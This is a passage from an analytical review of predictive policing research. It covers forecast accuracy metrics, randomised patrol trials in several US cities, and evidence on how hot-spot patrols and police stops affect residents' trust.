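The hit rate is the share of all crimes that happen inside the flagged cells. An analyst can raise it just by flagging more cells, and flagging the whole city gives 100%. The prediction accuracy index, or PAI, corrects for this by dividing the hit rate by the share of land flagged:

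PAI = (n ÷ N) ÷ (a ÷ A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the flagged cells, N is the number of crimes in the whole area, a is the flagged area and A is the whole area. Cells chosen at random have a PAI of about 1. In Maidstone, one of two Kent police districts in the trial, the flagged cells covered 0.11% of the land and contained 9.8% of the crimes, for a PAI of about 85. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, they covered 1.3% of the land and contained 4.7% of the crimes, for a PAI of 3.5.

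This doesn't mean that the forecasts were 24 times as good in Kent, because Maidstone district is more than eleven times as large as Southwest and the algorithm flagged the same number of cells in each. Adding empty farmland to a district increases A, and therefore the PAI, even though officers would still go to the same streets. The index is useful mainly for comparing methods over the same area, period and types of crime.

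Neither score measures the effect of patrol. In the example, flagging the arcade gives a hit rate of 10 out of 16, or 63%, and flagging the bars gives 38%. The arcade map scores better, but patrolling the arcade would prevent less than half as much crime as patrolling the bars. The scores also don't reflect harm unless the analyst weights the crimes by it.

Patrol can also distort the scores. If officers went to every flagged cell and prevented every crime there, the hit rate would be zero. Researchers avoid this with a silent test, in which nobody acts on the system's predictions.

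### Silent tests against human analysts

In Kent, the algorithm and a police analyst each marked 20 cells per district for every 12-hour shift on 58 days in early 2013, and officers saw neither map. In Southwest, officers received one of the two maps each day, and the researchers scored the other. About 9% of the cells appeared on both maps, so officers had seen some of the cells that were scored.

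| Area | Algorithm's hit rate | Analyst's hit rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.2 |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, although both missed more than 90% of crimes. The analysts may have been easy to beat. Mohler and colleagues later found that the analysts had done no better than a simple map of the past seven days' crime. The Los Angeles analysts concentrated on recent clusters, and the Kent analyst mainly followed information about known offenders.

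The algorithm used a full year of data, and its predictions changed slowly. In Southwest, 97% of its cells appeared again the next day and 62% appeared a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from identifying chronic hot spots rather than detecting aftershocks. Comparing it with a plain one-year crime map would have helped to separate these explanations, but the only plain crime maps the researchers scored covered three and seven days.

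A later comparison in Pittsburgh suggests that the plain map is hard to beat. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested ten forecasting methods on three years of serious violent crime. The cells flagged by a 12-month count of crimes contained the most crime for any flagged area up to 3% of the city, about the most that police can patrol effectively. A basic aftershock model was one of the two weakest methods. Aftershocks may matter more for burglary than for violence, so this doesn't refute the Los Angeles result, but a force should compare any product with a 12-month count before paying for it.

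### Whether better forecasts prevented more crime

Three Los Angeles police divisions tested the algorithm between November 2011 and January 2013, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day, an analyst and the algorithm drew separate maps, and a computer randomly chose which one officers would receive for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers spent whatever free time they had in the marked cells and decided for themselves what to do there. The trial covered 510 days, 249 with the algorithm's maps and 261 with the analysts'.

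Mohler and colleagues related each division's daily crime to the minutes officers spent in the marked cells. On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this meant 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%. The estimate for analyst days was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

This widely cited result doesn't show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. One estimate can be statistically significant and another not, even when the gap between them could easily be due to chance. Here the gap is about 0.0005 crimes per minute, with a standard error of about 0.0007. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which shares two authors with the trial, puts the reductions at 7.4% for the algorithm and 3.5% for the analysts, and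 says the data are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Yet its introduction credits the algorithm with doubling the amount of crime prevented. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that reviews evidence on criminal justice programmes, wrongly calls the difference statistically significant.

The 7.4% figure is also questionable because the maps were randomised by computer, but the time officers spent in the cells was not randomised. Officers went to the cells when they were free, and Mohler and colleagues infer from the length of the visits that new emergency calls determined how long officers could stay. A day with more crime brings more calls and leaves less time for the cells, so days with more patrol time would tend to have less crime even if patrol prevented none.

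The 7.4% fall in crime also looks too large. In the Southwest silent test, the algorithm's cells contained only 4.7% of the division's crime, so even if patrols had prevented all of it, a 7.4% fall would also need large reductions outside the cells.

The random choice of maps allows a simpler comparison of total crime on algorithm days and analyst days. The published counts add up to 1,938 crimes on algorithm days and 2,065 on analyst days. After adjusting for the number of days in each division, crime was about 1% lower with the algorithm. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% lower to 5% higher, even if crimes occur independently. This comparison provides almost no evidence that the algorithm had an advantage, though it doesn't rule out a useful one.

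Two of the trial's seven authors co-founded PredPol, three more sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. Random assignment and identical maps protect against some kinds of bias, and the researchers published enough numbers for others to find these weaknesses. Their financial stake is still a good reason to rely more on the numbers than on the summary.

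The algorithm's maps also changed where people were arrested. Brantingham and colleagues found about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's cells as inside the analysts', while total arrests in the divisions stayed level or fell slightly. Arrests per recorded crime were no higher in the algorithm's cells. People who lived or worked in those cells still saw more enforcement, an increase that would not show up in division-wide totals.

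Other evidence from PredPol's customers is weaker. R Street reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones that piloted the software in 2013, while it rose in zones without it. Nobody appears to have assigned the zones at random, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the patrols. Jabri compared PredPol boxes that officers received with boxes they didn't. That study is more convincing evidence that patrolling the boxes reduces serious crime, but it didn't compare the software with analysts' maps.

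A 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared forecasts with ordinary hot spot maps. Police randomly chose three of the six districts with the most property crime to receive forecast maps. The other three used maps of recent crime clusters, and both groups had overtime money for extra operations. The department's own statistical model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot cell over the next month. RAND, the research organisation that evaluated the trial, found no significant difference in property crime between the two groups.

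This design would isolate the value of the forecast if the three forecast districts used their maps in the same way, but they didn't. Two of them, under one commander, sent out pairs of officers who didn't have to answer routine calls. Property crime there fell by 35% relative to the control districts in the first four months. In the third, officers worked alone, also answered calls, and concentrated on truancy and drugs. Crime there didn't change significantly. All three districts had the same kind of forecast, so the forecast can't explain why their results differed. The way officers worked might explain it, but RAND had too few districts to tell. Monthly effort later fell by more than 60%, and the early gain disappeared.

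RAND also noticed that the predicted hot spots changed little over time, so officers may have learned little from the maps. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018) recommends checking how differently predictive and conventional maps would direct officers. The chief could do this in an afternoon. If 17 of the AI system's 20 cells are already on the force's own map, the system can improve on the force's choice of locations in only three cells.

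### The same forecasts with different patrols

A trial in Philadelphia kept the forecasting software the same and varied what officers did. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions, with five districts in each. The software, HunchLab, used past crime, land use, population data and the time of year to choose three 500-foot cells per district for each eight-hour shift. One three-month phase in 2015 targeted property crime during the day, and another, ending in January 2016, targeted violence at night. The control districts had no access to the forecasts.

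| What officers did | Property crime compared with control | Violent crime compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Heard about the cells at roll call | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Same, plus a dedicated marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Same, plus a dedicated unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For marked cars and property crime, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 73% to a rise of 78%. The 31% fall amounts to about three crimes per district over three months, according to Ratcliffe's own summary, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2024). Property crime was also about 40% less likely in the eight hours after the marked cars' shift, which may mean their effect lasted, but this result wasn't significant either (p = 0.07).

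The trial found no benefit for violence, but there were too few violent crimes to test for one reliably. The five control districts had only 24 in their target areas during the whole phase, so a few incidents could produce a large percentage change. For the same reason, the table is not evidence that patrol made violence worse.

The control districts also served as a silent test. Their average PAI for property crime was between 8 and 25, so the forecasts were much better than random. Ratcliffe and colleagues report a second score, the prediction efficiency index, which divides the number of crimes in the forecast cells by the most that any three cells could have contained. It averaged between 0.18 and 0.33. Both scores measure the forecasts before any officer responds to them. They would be the same whether a force planned to send a marked car to the cells or only to mention them at roll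 call, though a marked car seems more likely to reduce property crime.

Patrols can also stray from the areas the map assigns. One-way streets forced cars to keep leaving their cells and circling back, and the researchers included the surrounding cells in the results. On observed shifts, at least half of the dedicated cars were in their target areas for only about three and a half of the eight hours. Officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring, so HunchLab had added some randomness to its choices, which made them less accurate.

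### Chronic and temporary hot spots

Pittsburgh's trial comes closest to showing how expected crime and the effect of patrol combine. Each week for a year from November 2017, Fitzpatrick and colleagues selected three chronic and three temporary hot spots in each treated area, 36 in total across the city's six police zones. They chose the chronic hot spots using the 12-month count. They chose the temporary ones using a neural network, a flexible statistical model, to predict where violence would rise above a cell's usual level.

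The researchers split each zone in half and showed officers the hot spots in only one half, switching halves every week. They recorded the hot spots in the other half as controls. The treated hot spots got an average of 35.5 minutes of patrol a day. The table covers homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, excluding domestic incidents. Its counts are calculated from the published reductions.

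| | Crimes at control hot spots | Crimes at treated hot spots | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | 19 (23.8%) |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | 5 (33.3%) |
| All | 95 | 71 | 24 (25.3%) |

The same amount of patrol time prevented a larger fraction of crime at temporary hot spots but almost four times as many crimes at chronic ones. The fraction prevented, e, was 1.4 times as high at temporary hot spots, but expected crime, λ, was more than five times as high at chronic ones. In this case, ranking places by expected crime also gave the better patrol plan.

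The difference between 33.3% and 23.8% could easily be due to chance. If we treat the crimes as independent, the interval for temporary hot spots runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 50%, and even the overall interval runs from a 45% fall to a 2% rise. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report a clearly significant effect, but their estimate relates crime to the number of patrols each hot spot received, which officers partly decided. They checked whether officers favoured the more violent cells and found no sign of it, so their estimate is more credible than the similar one from Los Angeles.

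In Pittsburgh, only foot patrols, not car patrols, were associated with less violence, although marked cars had produced the most promising result for property crime in Philadelphia. Pittsburgh's officers chose whether to walk or drive and were expected to spend about 15 minutes on a foot patrol but only five in a car, so the trial doesn't cleanly compare the two.

Treated hot spots had 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims of serious violence than control hot spots, a statistically significant fall of 39.7%. Officers had instructions to engage with residents and avoid aggressive enforcement, and they made four arrests during, or within half an hour after, more than 24,000 patrols. The low number of arrests doesn't rule out an increase in other kinds of police contact, such as stops.

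Targeting temporary hot spots also spreads patrol more widely. Over the year, they covered 9% of Pittsburgh, compared with 1.8% for chronic hot spots. A force might accept preventing fewer crimes in exchange for that wider spread, but its plan would then get a lower accuracy score.

### What a low success rate can mean

The Markup's news investigation *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or below 0.5%, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives success rates of 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

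Plainfield's police told reporters that they had never used the predictions to direct patrols, so the city had accidentally run something close to a silent test. The reporters still excluded 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box, in case the visit had prevented a crime.

The success rate is the share of predictions followed by a matching crime, while the hit rate is the share of crimes that a prediction matched. For the same forecasts, the hit rate was 10% (34 of 336 crimes). The success rate had to be low because the software made 80 predictions a day in a city with about 1.1 reported crimes of the predicted types a day. Even if every crime had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4%.

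The Markup concludes that the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. On average, about nine robbery and assault boxes were active at once, covering about 2% of Plainfield's six square miles at the 600-foot size the reporters used. Yet 14% of those crimes occurred in them, roughly seven times the random rate. The burglary boxes covered about 3% of the area and contained 7% of burglaries, only twice the random rate. Doing better than random placement is also a very low standard. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, another former customer, wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

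Forecasts can have a low success rate even in places where regular patrol is worthwhile, because crime is rare in any single block on any single shift. Pittsburgh's control hot spots had 95 serious violent crimes in 1,872 weeks of observation. The chance of such a crime during a period as long as one Plainfield shift was therefore about 0.3%, lower than the 0.6% success rate for violence in Plainfield. Yet patrol at Pittsburgh's hot spots apparently reduced violence by a quarter.

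The audit doesn't show that patrol would have worked in Plainfield either, because nobody tried it. David Weisburd, who co-led the Minneapolis trial, told The Markup that predicting crime where it doesn't occur is "destructive", since police contact can have bad consequences.

### Estimating where patrol works best

To rank places by benefit, an analyst has to estimate how the effect of patrol varies between them. Statisticians write this as:

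τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

This is the average difference that patrol makes at places with features x, such as nearby bars, the time of day or the level of past violence. Marketers use similar methods, often called uplift modelling, to find customers whom an advert would persuade rather than those who would buy anyway.

The analyst starts with data from a trial that randomly assigned patrol among many places, including each place's features before the trial. The analyst fits one statistical model to the treated places to predict crime with patrol, and another to the control places to predict crime without it. For a new place, the difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of patrol. The analyst can multiply this effect by a harm weight, divide it by officer-hours and rank places by the result. To check the ranking, the analyst applies it to trial places left out of both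 models. The difference in crime between treated and control places should be larger among the highest-ranked places than among the rest.

Such methods need far more data than most patrol trials produce. A year of data from the Pittsburgh trial wasn't enough to distinguish patrol's effects at two kinds of hot spot, let alone dozens. An analyst who tries enough features will eventually find a kind of place where patrol seems very effective just by chance. One safeguard is to pull each estimate towards the overall average unless the evidence for a difference is strong. Using ordinary police records instead of a trial is riskier, because they can make patrol appear to cause crime, as they did in Indianapolis. None of the trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh chose places by estimated benefit.

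Risk terrain modelling is more practical because it maps physical features that attract crime, and so suggests something to change as well as forecasting risk. In Newark, the method linked aggravated assaults to vacant lots, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. R Street reports that tailored responses to such maps reduced crime in several American cities. It sees more promise in explaining why a place is dangerous than in predicting crime better than a skilled analyst. That seems right, although the reductions in crime depend on the responses as well as the maps.

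No randomised trials of forecasting software appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. A speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) was still calling for such trials to validate the models. The existing trials allow a rough estimate of how much patrol it takes to prevent one crime.

| Trial | Crimes | Patrol time counted | Hours per crime prevented |
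|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, algorithm's maps | Burglary and vehicle crime | Time logged in the cells | 17 |
| Philadelphia, marked cars | Property crime | Full shifts of each car | 240 |
| Pittsburgh, all hot spots | Serious violence | Officer time at hot spots | 320 |

All three figures are very uncertain, and the Los Angeles one is probably far too optimistic because busy days had more crime and less patrol. Pittsburgh's is the most relevant to the chief, who wants to reduce serious violence. Forty officer-hours a day come to 14,600 a year, which at Pittsburgh's rate would prevent about 45 serious violent crimes. That would meet the 10% target only if the city has about 450 or fewer such crimes a year and patrol works as well in the AI system's cells as it did in Pittsburgh's.

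## What field experiments found about community trust

The chief in the invented case also promised not to lower residents' trust in the police. Field experiments that added modest patrol at hot spots found little lasting change in residents' opinions of the police. This is reassuring for a plan that adds a few hours of visible patrol a week, but much less so for one built on frequent stops. The evidence is also limited, since only seven of the 65 hot spot studies that Braga and colleagues reviewed examined police-community relations.

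### What trust surveys ask

"Trust" covers several opinions, which researchers measure with separate questions. They usually ask people how much they agree with a series of statements and combine the answers into a scale.

| Opinion | What a typical question asks |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How well do police prevent crime in this neighbourhood? |
| Procedural justice | Are officers courteous, honest and fair? |
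| Legitimacy | Do police have rightful authority that people should obey? |
| Fear | Do you feel safe walking here after dark? |
| Perceived harassment | Do police mistreat people on this street? |
| Willingness to cooperate | Would you report a crime or help officers? |

Procedural justice means that police treat people fairly by letting them have a say, staying neutral, showing respect and acting from trustworthy motives. Legitimacy is people's belief that the police have rightful authority and deserve cooperation. According to an influential theory, fair treatment increases legitimacy, and people who see the police as legitimate are more likely to obey the law and help officers. If the theory is right, people's views of police fairness and legitimacy should eventually rise or fall together.

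People's views of how officers behave, how well they fight crime, and how safe they make a street can easily change in different directions in the short run. A burglary victim may find the officers polite and still think they are useless at catching burglars. A mother may feel safer with a patrol car outside but resent the officers who search her son. In a Phoenix survey described in the Manhattan Institute's *It's Not as Bad as People Think the Place Is*, most residents of hot spot streets wanted more police on their block. That shows demand for protection, but people can want the police to protect them without trusting the police.

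Opinions of police also change at different speeds. One rude officer can change someone's view of how police behave on their street, but beliefs about police authority also come from the news, relatives' stories and years of experience, so a few months of patrol may not change them much. A claim that a patrol plan "maintained trust" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which opinion the survey measured.

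### More police at hot spots

The first experiment designed to test whether hot spots policing damages residents' opinions took place in Redlands, Ontario and Colton, three suburban cities outside Los Angeles. Weisburd, Hinkle and colleagues (2010), in *Legitimacy, Fear and Collective Efficacy in Crime Hot Spots*, randomly chose 55 of 110 street segments for about three extra hours of police attention a week over six months. Officers followed the "broken windows" approach, based on the idea that reducing litter, graffiti, public drinking and similar disorder makes residents feel safer and more willing to keep order themselves. They dealt with 2,025 social problems and 1,293 physical ones, using citations and arrests as a last resort.

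Interviewers telephoned 836 residents and businesses before the work began, a response rate of 38%, and got usable answers from 371 of them afterwards. Fear and perceived police legitimacy both fell slightly on treated and control streets, with no significant difference between the two groups. The only clear change was that people on treated streets noticed more physical disorder, perhaps because officers were drawing attention to it.

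Interviewing the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect. The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect on legitimacy of about 0.2 points worse to 0.7 points better, on a scale where one person's score typically moved about two points between interviews. That is good evidence that this amount of policing did not seriously damage legitimacy among the people who answered. However, 347 of the first 836 interviews were with people speaking for businesses.

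Philadelphia's trial used more intensive policing but a much weaker survey. Ratcliffe, Groff and colleagues (*Citizens' reactions to hot spots policing*, 2015) studied 81 violent hot spots: 20 with foot patrol, 20 with problem solving, 20 where officers focused on known offenders, and 21 controls. They mailed 7,375 questionnaires before the interventions and again afterwards, and about 9% came back each time. None of the three approaches significantly changed any of the seven survey scales, which covered satisfaction, procedural justice, safety, and perceptions of violence, property crime, physical disorder and social disorder.

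Offender-focused policing was the approach that cut violent crime, by 42%, but nearby residents did not feel safer or think better of the police, so a force can't assume that reducing violence will build trust. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that residents hadn't noticed the work, because officers targeted a small number of offenders and were not very visible to the public.

The survey could also have missed a real fall in trust. For offender-focused policing, the 95% interval for procedural justice runs from 1.8 points worse to 0.5 points better. Recent victims of violent crime scored about 1.2 points lower than other people on the same scale, so the data can't rule out harm larger than that gap. To protect confidentiality, the researchers did not record which hot spot each reply came from, so they couldn't check whether opinions fell in the places with the most police activity.

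The St. Louis County trial, reported in *St. Louis County Hot Spots in Residential Areas (SCHIRA) Final Report* (Kochel, Burruss and Weisburd, 2015), tracked opinions for longer. It randomly assigned 71 residential hot spots to directed patrol (20), problem solving (20) or normal policing (31) for five months. Under directed patrol, officers aimed to double their time at each hot spot from 2.25 to 4.5 hours a week. Interviewers completed 2,851 surveys, mostly face to face, before the five months began, just after they ended, and six to nine months later. In each round, they got responses from between 22% and 33% of the sampled addresses.

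| Opinion, compared with normal policing | Just after directed patrol | Six to nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Fell more | No difference |
| Procedural justice and trust | Rose less | No difference |
| Police misconduct | Perceptions fell more | Perceptions fell more |
| Willingness to cooperate | No clear change reported | Rose more |
| Competence and satisfaction | No difference | No difference |

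The early fall in legitimacy is less certain than the table suggests. The final report describes declines under both directed patrol and problem solving. The journal version, *Assessing community consequences of implementing hot spots policing in residential areas* (Kochel and Weisburd, 2017), reports that the decline under directed patrol was not significant and finds no significant harm from problem solving. The researchers measured eight opinions for two kinds of policing at two later times. Among these 32 comparisons, one or two would normally look significant by chance, so any isolated result, good or bad, deserves some suspicion.

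Opinions had recovered by the last round of interviews, but the extra patrols had then been over for at least six months. The trial therefore suggests that a short burst of patrol does no lasting harm, but it can't show whether opinions would recover while the patrols continued. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective" at improving relations between residents and officers, which is fair if improvement was the aim. A chief who only wants to avoid harm could read the same results more favourably.

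A later trial by Taylor and colleagues, in which officers tried to involve residents in solving problems at 102 hot spots, has similar limits. *The Effects of Hot Spot Policing on Community Experiences and Perceptions* (Koper, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports few effects on residents' views, with some signs of better legitimacy and less perceived misconduct in one of the two cities. Researchers surveyed 1,082 people in person before the programme but, because of the pandemic, surveyed 768 people by post and internet afterwards. This change affected treated and control places alike, so it needn't have favoured either group, but it may have changed who answered and how frankly.

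NORC's *Community-Infused and Problem-Oriented Policing* found that people in those cities who saw more patrol and more friendly contact had better opinions of the police. This is not good evidence for more patrol, because officers may have been friendlier on streets where people already liked them, and residents who like the police may remember more of the friendly encounters. The random comparison avoids both problems and showed no general improvement.

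Problem solving has a similar record elsewhere. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, a review of trials and other evaluations, found six studies that measured fairness, legitimacy or satisfaction, and they generally showed little change. In Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, police tried to build collective action among residents, and *Building collective action at crime hot spots* found that people at the treated hot spots reported more to the police. Like any rise in reporting, this could increase the chief's count of publicly reported crime and make a successful program look like a failure.

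### Changing how officers behave

These trials all changed the amount or type of policing, but a trial in Tucson, Arizona; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Houston, Texas, compared two ways for officers to behave at hot spots that got similar amounts of patrol. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) selected 40 residential hot spots in each city and randomly assigned half to officers trained in procedural justice and half to comparison officers. The work lasted nine months in each city.

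Only 28 officers took part. The researchers matched them in pairs by background and experience, then randomly chose one from each pair for 40 hours of training over five days. The course covered why people distrust police, the four parts of fair treatment, role play, work with people in mental distress, and how to apply these lessons at hot spots. Trained officers were told to build trust as well as reduce crime. Comparison officers got half a day on hot spot tactics and record keeping, and concentrated on crime alone. The trial therefore tested the training and instructions together and can't separate their effects.

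Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public. Trained officers did better at listening, staying neutral and showing respect, and they were less often disrespectful. Their overall score was 0.39 standard deviations higher, a small to moderate difference. They also made over 60% fewer arrests than the comparison officers, after adjustment for each officer's earlier arrests.

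Interviewers aimed to survey seven households on each street before and after the trial. About a third of sampled households answered, except in Houston's second round, when the pandemic forced them to interview by telephone and only 17% answered.

| Outcome at hot spots with trained officers | Result compared with other hot spots |
|---|---|
| Belief that police harass or mistreat people | Lower by 0.47 standard deviations |
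| Belief that police use too much force | Lower by 0.34 standard deviations |
| Perceived procedural justice | No significant difference |
| Legitimacy, on the street and citywide | No significant difference |
| Recorded crime incidents | 14% lower (p = 0.015) |
| Residents' calls about crime | 9% lower (p = 0.20) |

The results on harassment and force are encouraging but not conclusive. Each comes from a single question, and the gaps are only about 0.13 points on a four-point scale. More than half of the harassment gap arose because opinions got worse at the comparison hot spots. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the direction they hoped for. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, to about 0.01 for harassment and 0.06 for force, so the result on force is borderline.

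Surprisingly, residents' ratings of procedural justice didn't improve even though observers saw officers treat people more fairly. One reason may be that the trained officers accounted for only 49% to 61% of police time at their hot spots, while untrained colleagues still answered emergency calls. Many surveyed residents may also never have met a trained officer. Weisburd and colleagues accept that their findings don't support the theory that fair treatment raises legitimacy, but suggest that researchers may need to measure legitimacy differently.

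The fall in recorded crime could also reflect fewer arrests. The count included drug and disorder offences, so officers who make far fewer arrests could record fewer crimes without preventing any. The researchers reply that the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway. This weakens the objection, but officers can also write fewer reports without changing their arrests.

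Residents' calls avoid this problem, but the published result implies a 95% interval from about 22% fewer calls to 5% more. If residents became more willing to call, the number of calls could also understate a real fall in crime. The trial therefore supports the claim that officers can be more respectful and arrest fewer people without a large rise in crime more strongly than the claim that respect reduces crime by 14%.

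The result also depends on very few people. Fourteen trained officers covered all 60 hot spots in their group, but in the published models each hot spot counts as a separate test. If two or three of the officers were unusually good at calming arguments, the results would look more certain than they are. A force with hundreds of patrol officers couldn't be sure of getting the same effect from the same course.

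For the chief, the main limit is that hot spots in both groups received patrol, so the trial shows only how officers' behaviour affected opinions where they were already present. It can't show how trust would change if police sent those officers to streets that had no extra patrol before, which is what the AI system proposes.

### Friendly visits and community policing

Direct contact with officers can change opinions more clearly. In New Haven, Connecticut, Kyle Peyton, Michael Sierra-Arévalo and David Rand randomly chose residents to receive a short, friendly home visit from uniformed officers who weren't investigating anything. A single visit improved opinions of the police, including views of their legitimacy, and the improvement was still detectable three weeks later. In a 2019 MIT Sloan announcement, the researchers recommend such contact but caution that community policing won't end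 police brutality or fix a lack of accountability.

In New Haven, researchers surveyed people whom officers had set out to meet. Hot spot surveys sample from all residents, including people who never spoke to an officer. This difference could explain why a ten-minute conversation appears to do more for trust than months of patrol. But the visits were about the friendliest contact police can offer, and three weeks is a short time, so the result doesn't show that routine patrol would have the same effect.

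Such gains have been hard to achieve in larger programmes. In *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021) ran coordinated trials in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. Police in randomly chosen areas held community meetings, set up ways to report crimes and abuse, and tried to solve problems that residents raised. The programmes reached about 9 million people. Researchers surveyed 18,382 residents and 874 officers using common questions. They had registered their analysis in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most flattering results afterwards.

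Trust, cooperation and crime did not improve in any of the six countries. Blair and colleagues did enough interviews to rule out even small average gains or harms. But police carried out the plans unevenly. Commanders and officers moved to other posts, forces lacked the resources to act on complaints, and no site substantially increased foot patrols. The trials are strong evidence that announcing community policing and holding meetings doesn't build trust by itself, but residents got too little extra patrol for the trials to show much about its effects.

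Blair and colleagues also reviewed 43 earlier randomised trials of different parts of community policing. Of 11 estimates of how more police presence affects opinions of the police, five were positive, four showed no effect and two were mixed. These results give some support to visible patrol, but most of the trials took place in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, where people may expect different things of an officer than they do in Monrovia or rural Uganda.

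### Why "no harm to trust" goes too far

Weisburd and colleagues, working in California, concluded that worries about concentrated patrol damaging trust "may be overstated". Many researchers go further and conclude from the hot spot trials that it does not damage trust. The more cautious conclusion is right, but only for the policing that these trials delivered and the people who answered the surveys.

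| Trial | Planned extra police time per hot spot | Share who answered |
|---|---|---|
| California | 3 hours a week | 38%, then 59% of those addresses |
| St. Louis County, directed patrol | 2.25 hours a week | 22% to 33% |
| Philadelphia, foot patrol | At least 40 hours a week | 9% |

The experiments in California and St. Louis County added little police time. Directed patrol in St. Louis County added about 19 minutes a day, and residents there didn't report seeing police significantly more often than before. A change in patrol that people don't notice can hardly change their opinions. The AI system's plan would give each of its 20 cells 14 officer-hours a week. If officers patrol alone, that is nearly five times the extra time in California.

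Philadelphia's foot patrols were much more intensive, so low dosage can't explain that result. But more than 90% of the questionnaires there were never returned, partly because many of the properties were vacant. The people who replied seem unrepresentative in age and sex, although Ratcliffe and colleagues compared them with census figures and found no evidence of systematic bias. People aged 18 to 29 made up about 11% of respondents but roughly a quarter of adults in those areas, and fewer than a third of respondents were men.

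Young men are also the people police are most likely to stop. A survey that mostly reaches older women could show stable trust while young men on the same streets grow to hate the police. The response rate alone doesn't prove this happened, since people who ignore surveys may think much like those who answer. But the survey underrepresents young men, whose opinions matter most for a plan based on stops.

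Even a perfect household survey would miss some of the people police deal with. The trials in California, St. Louis County and the three procedural justice cities interviewed only adults, so they left out any 16-year-old whom officers searched. They also left out anyone stopped while passing through. Police around a station or a row of bars may deal mainly with people who live elsewhere.

During earlier police crackdowns on prostitution and drugs in Jersey City, residents near the targeted sites may have felt less safe as police activity increased, according to a later analysis cited by Braga and colleagues. This evidence is weaker than the California trial because the analysis wasn't based on random assignment. But the crackdowns were much more aggressive than the policing in that trial, and a heavy police presence could plausibly make people think crime is getting worse.

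### What happens to people who are stopped

The evidence on intensive stops looks quite different from the evidence on visible patrol. *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 studies, 33 American and seven European. Places with more pedestrian stops had 13% less crime than comparison places, and crime nearby also fell by 7%. Opinions of the police were 0.38 standard deviations worse among people they had stopped than among people they hadn't. The people who had been stopped also had 46% higher odds of mental health problems and 36% higher odds of physical health problems, and they reported committing more crime themselves.

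In New York, the best-known case, recorded stops rose from 160,851 in 2003 to 685,000 in 2011. Research cited by Petersen and colleagues found that Black New Yorkers were over six times as likely as White New Yorkers to be stopped. It also found that often fewer than 3% of stops led police to seize drugs or weapons and fewer than 7% led to an arrest. At those rates, more than 90% of stops would lead to neither.

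The New York stops were not randomly assigned, and only one study in the review was a randomised trial. The rest are quasi-experiments, which compare people or places with similar ones that had fewer stops. Officers may stop people who already dislike them, are unwell or commit more crime. Many studies also measured stops and opinions at the same time, so they can't show which came first. The true effect of a stop on trust could therefore be well below 0.38 standard deviations.

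The effect is unlikely to be zero, though. The harm to mental health was larger for young people, and a separate review, *Police legitimacy and procedural justice for children and youth*, found that intrusive stops were associated with lower ratings of fairness among Black, Hispanic and White youths. In one of its studies, young people who had frequent contact with police tended to see them as less legitimate than those who had little contact. These findings are also correlations, but like the New Haven trial, they suggest that personal contact affects opinions, for better or worse.

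Petersen and colleagues also found that surveys of whole areas showed no change in attitudes where police made more stops. They suggest that the harm may be limited to the people stopped. This is possible, but simple arithmetic would produce the same result even if the harm were severe. If police stop a share q of residents and each person's opinion falls by δ on average, the area's average falls by:

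q × δ

If officers stop 5% of residents and the full 0.38 standard deviations is an effect of the stops, the area's average falls by 0.05 × 0.38, or about 0.02 standard deviations. A survey would need about 43,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this. With 500 in each group, officers would have to stop nearly half of all residents for the survey to be likely to detect the change. An area survey can therefore show no significant change even if the stops have harmed hundreds of people.

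The harm could also spread through families and friends, which would further lower average trust in the area. None of these trials measured that directly. The safest reading is that stops probably damage trust among the people stopped, but by an unknown amount that ordinary resident surveys are poorly suited to measure.

### What a patrol plan has to specify

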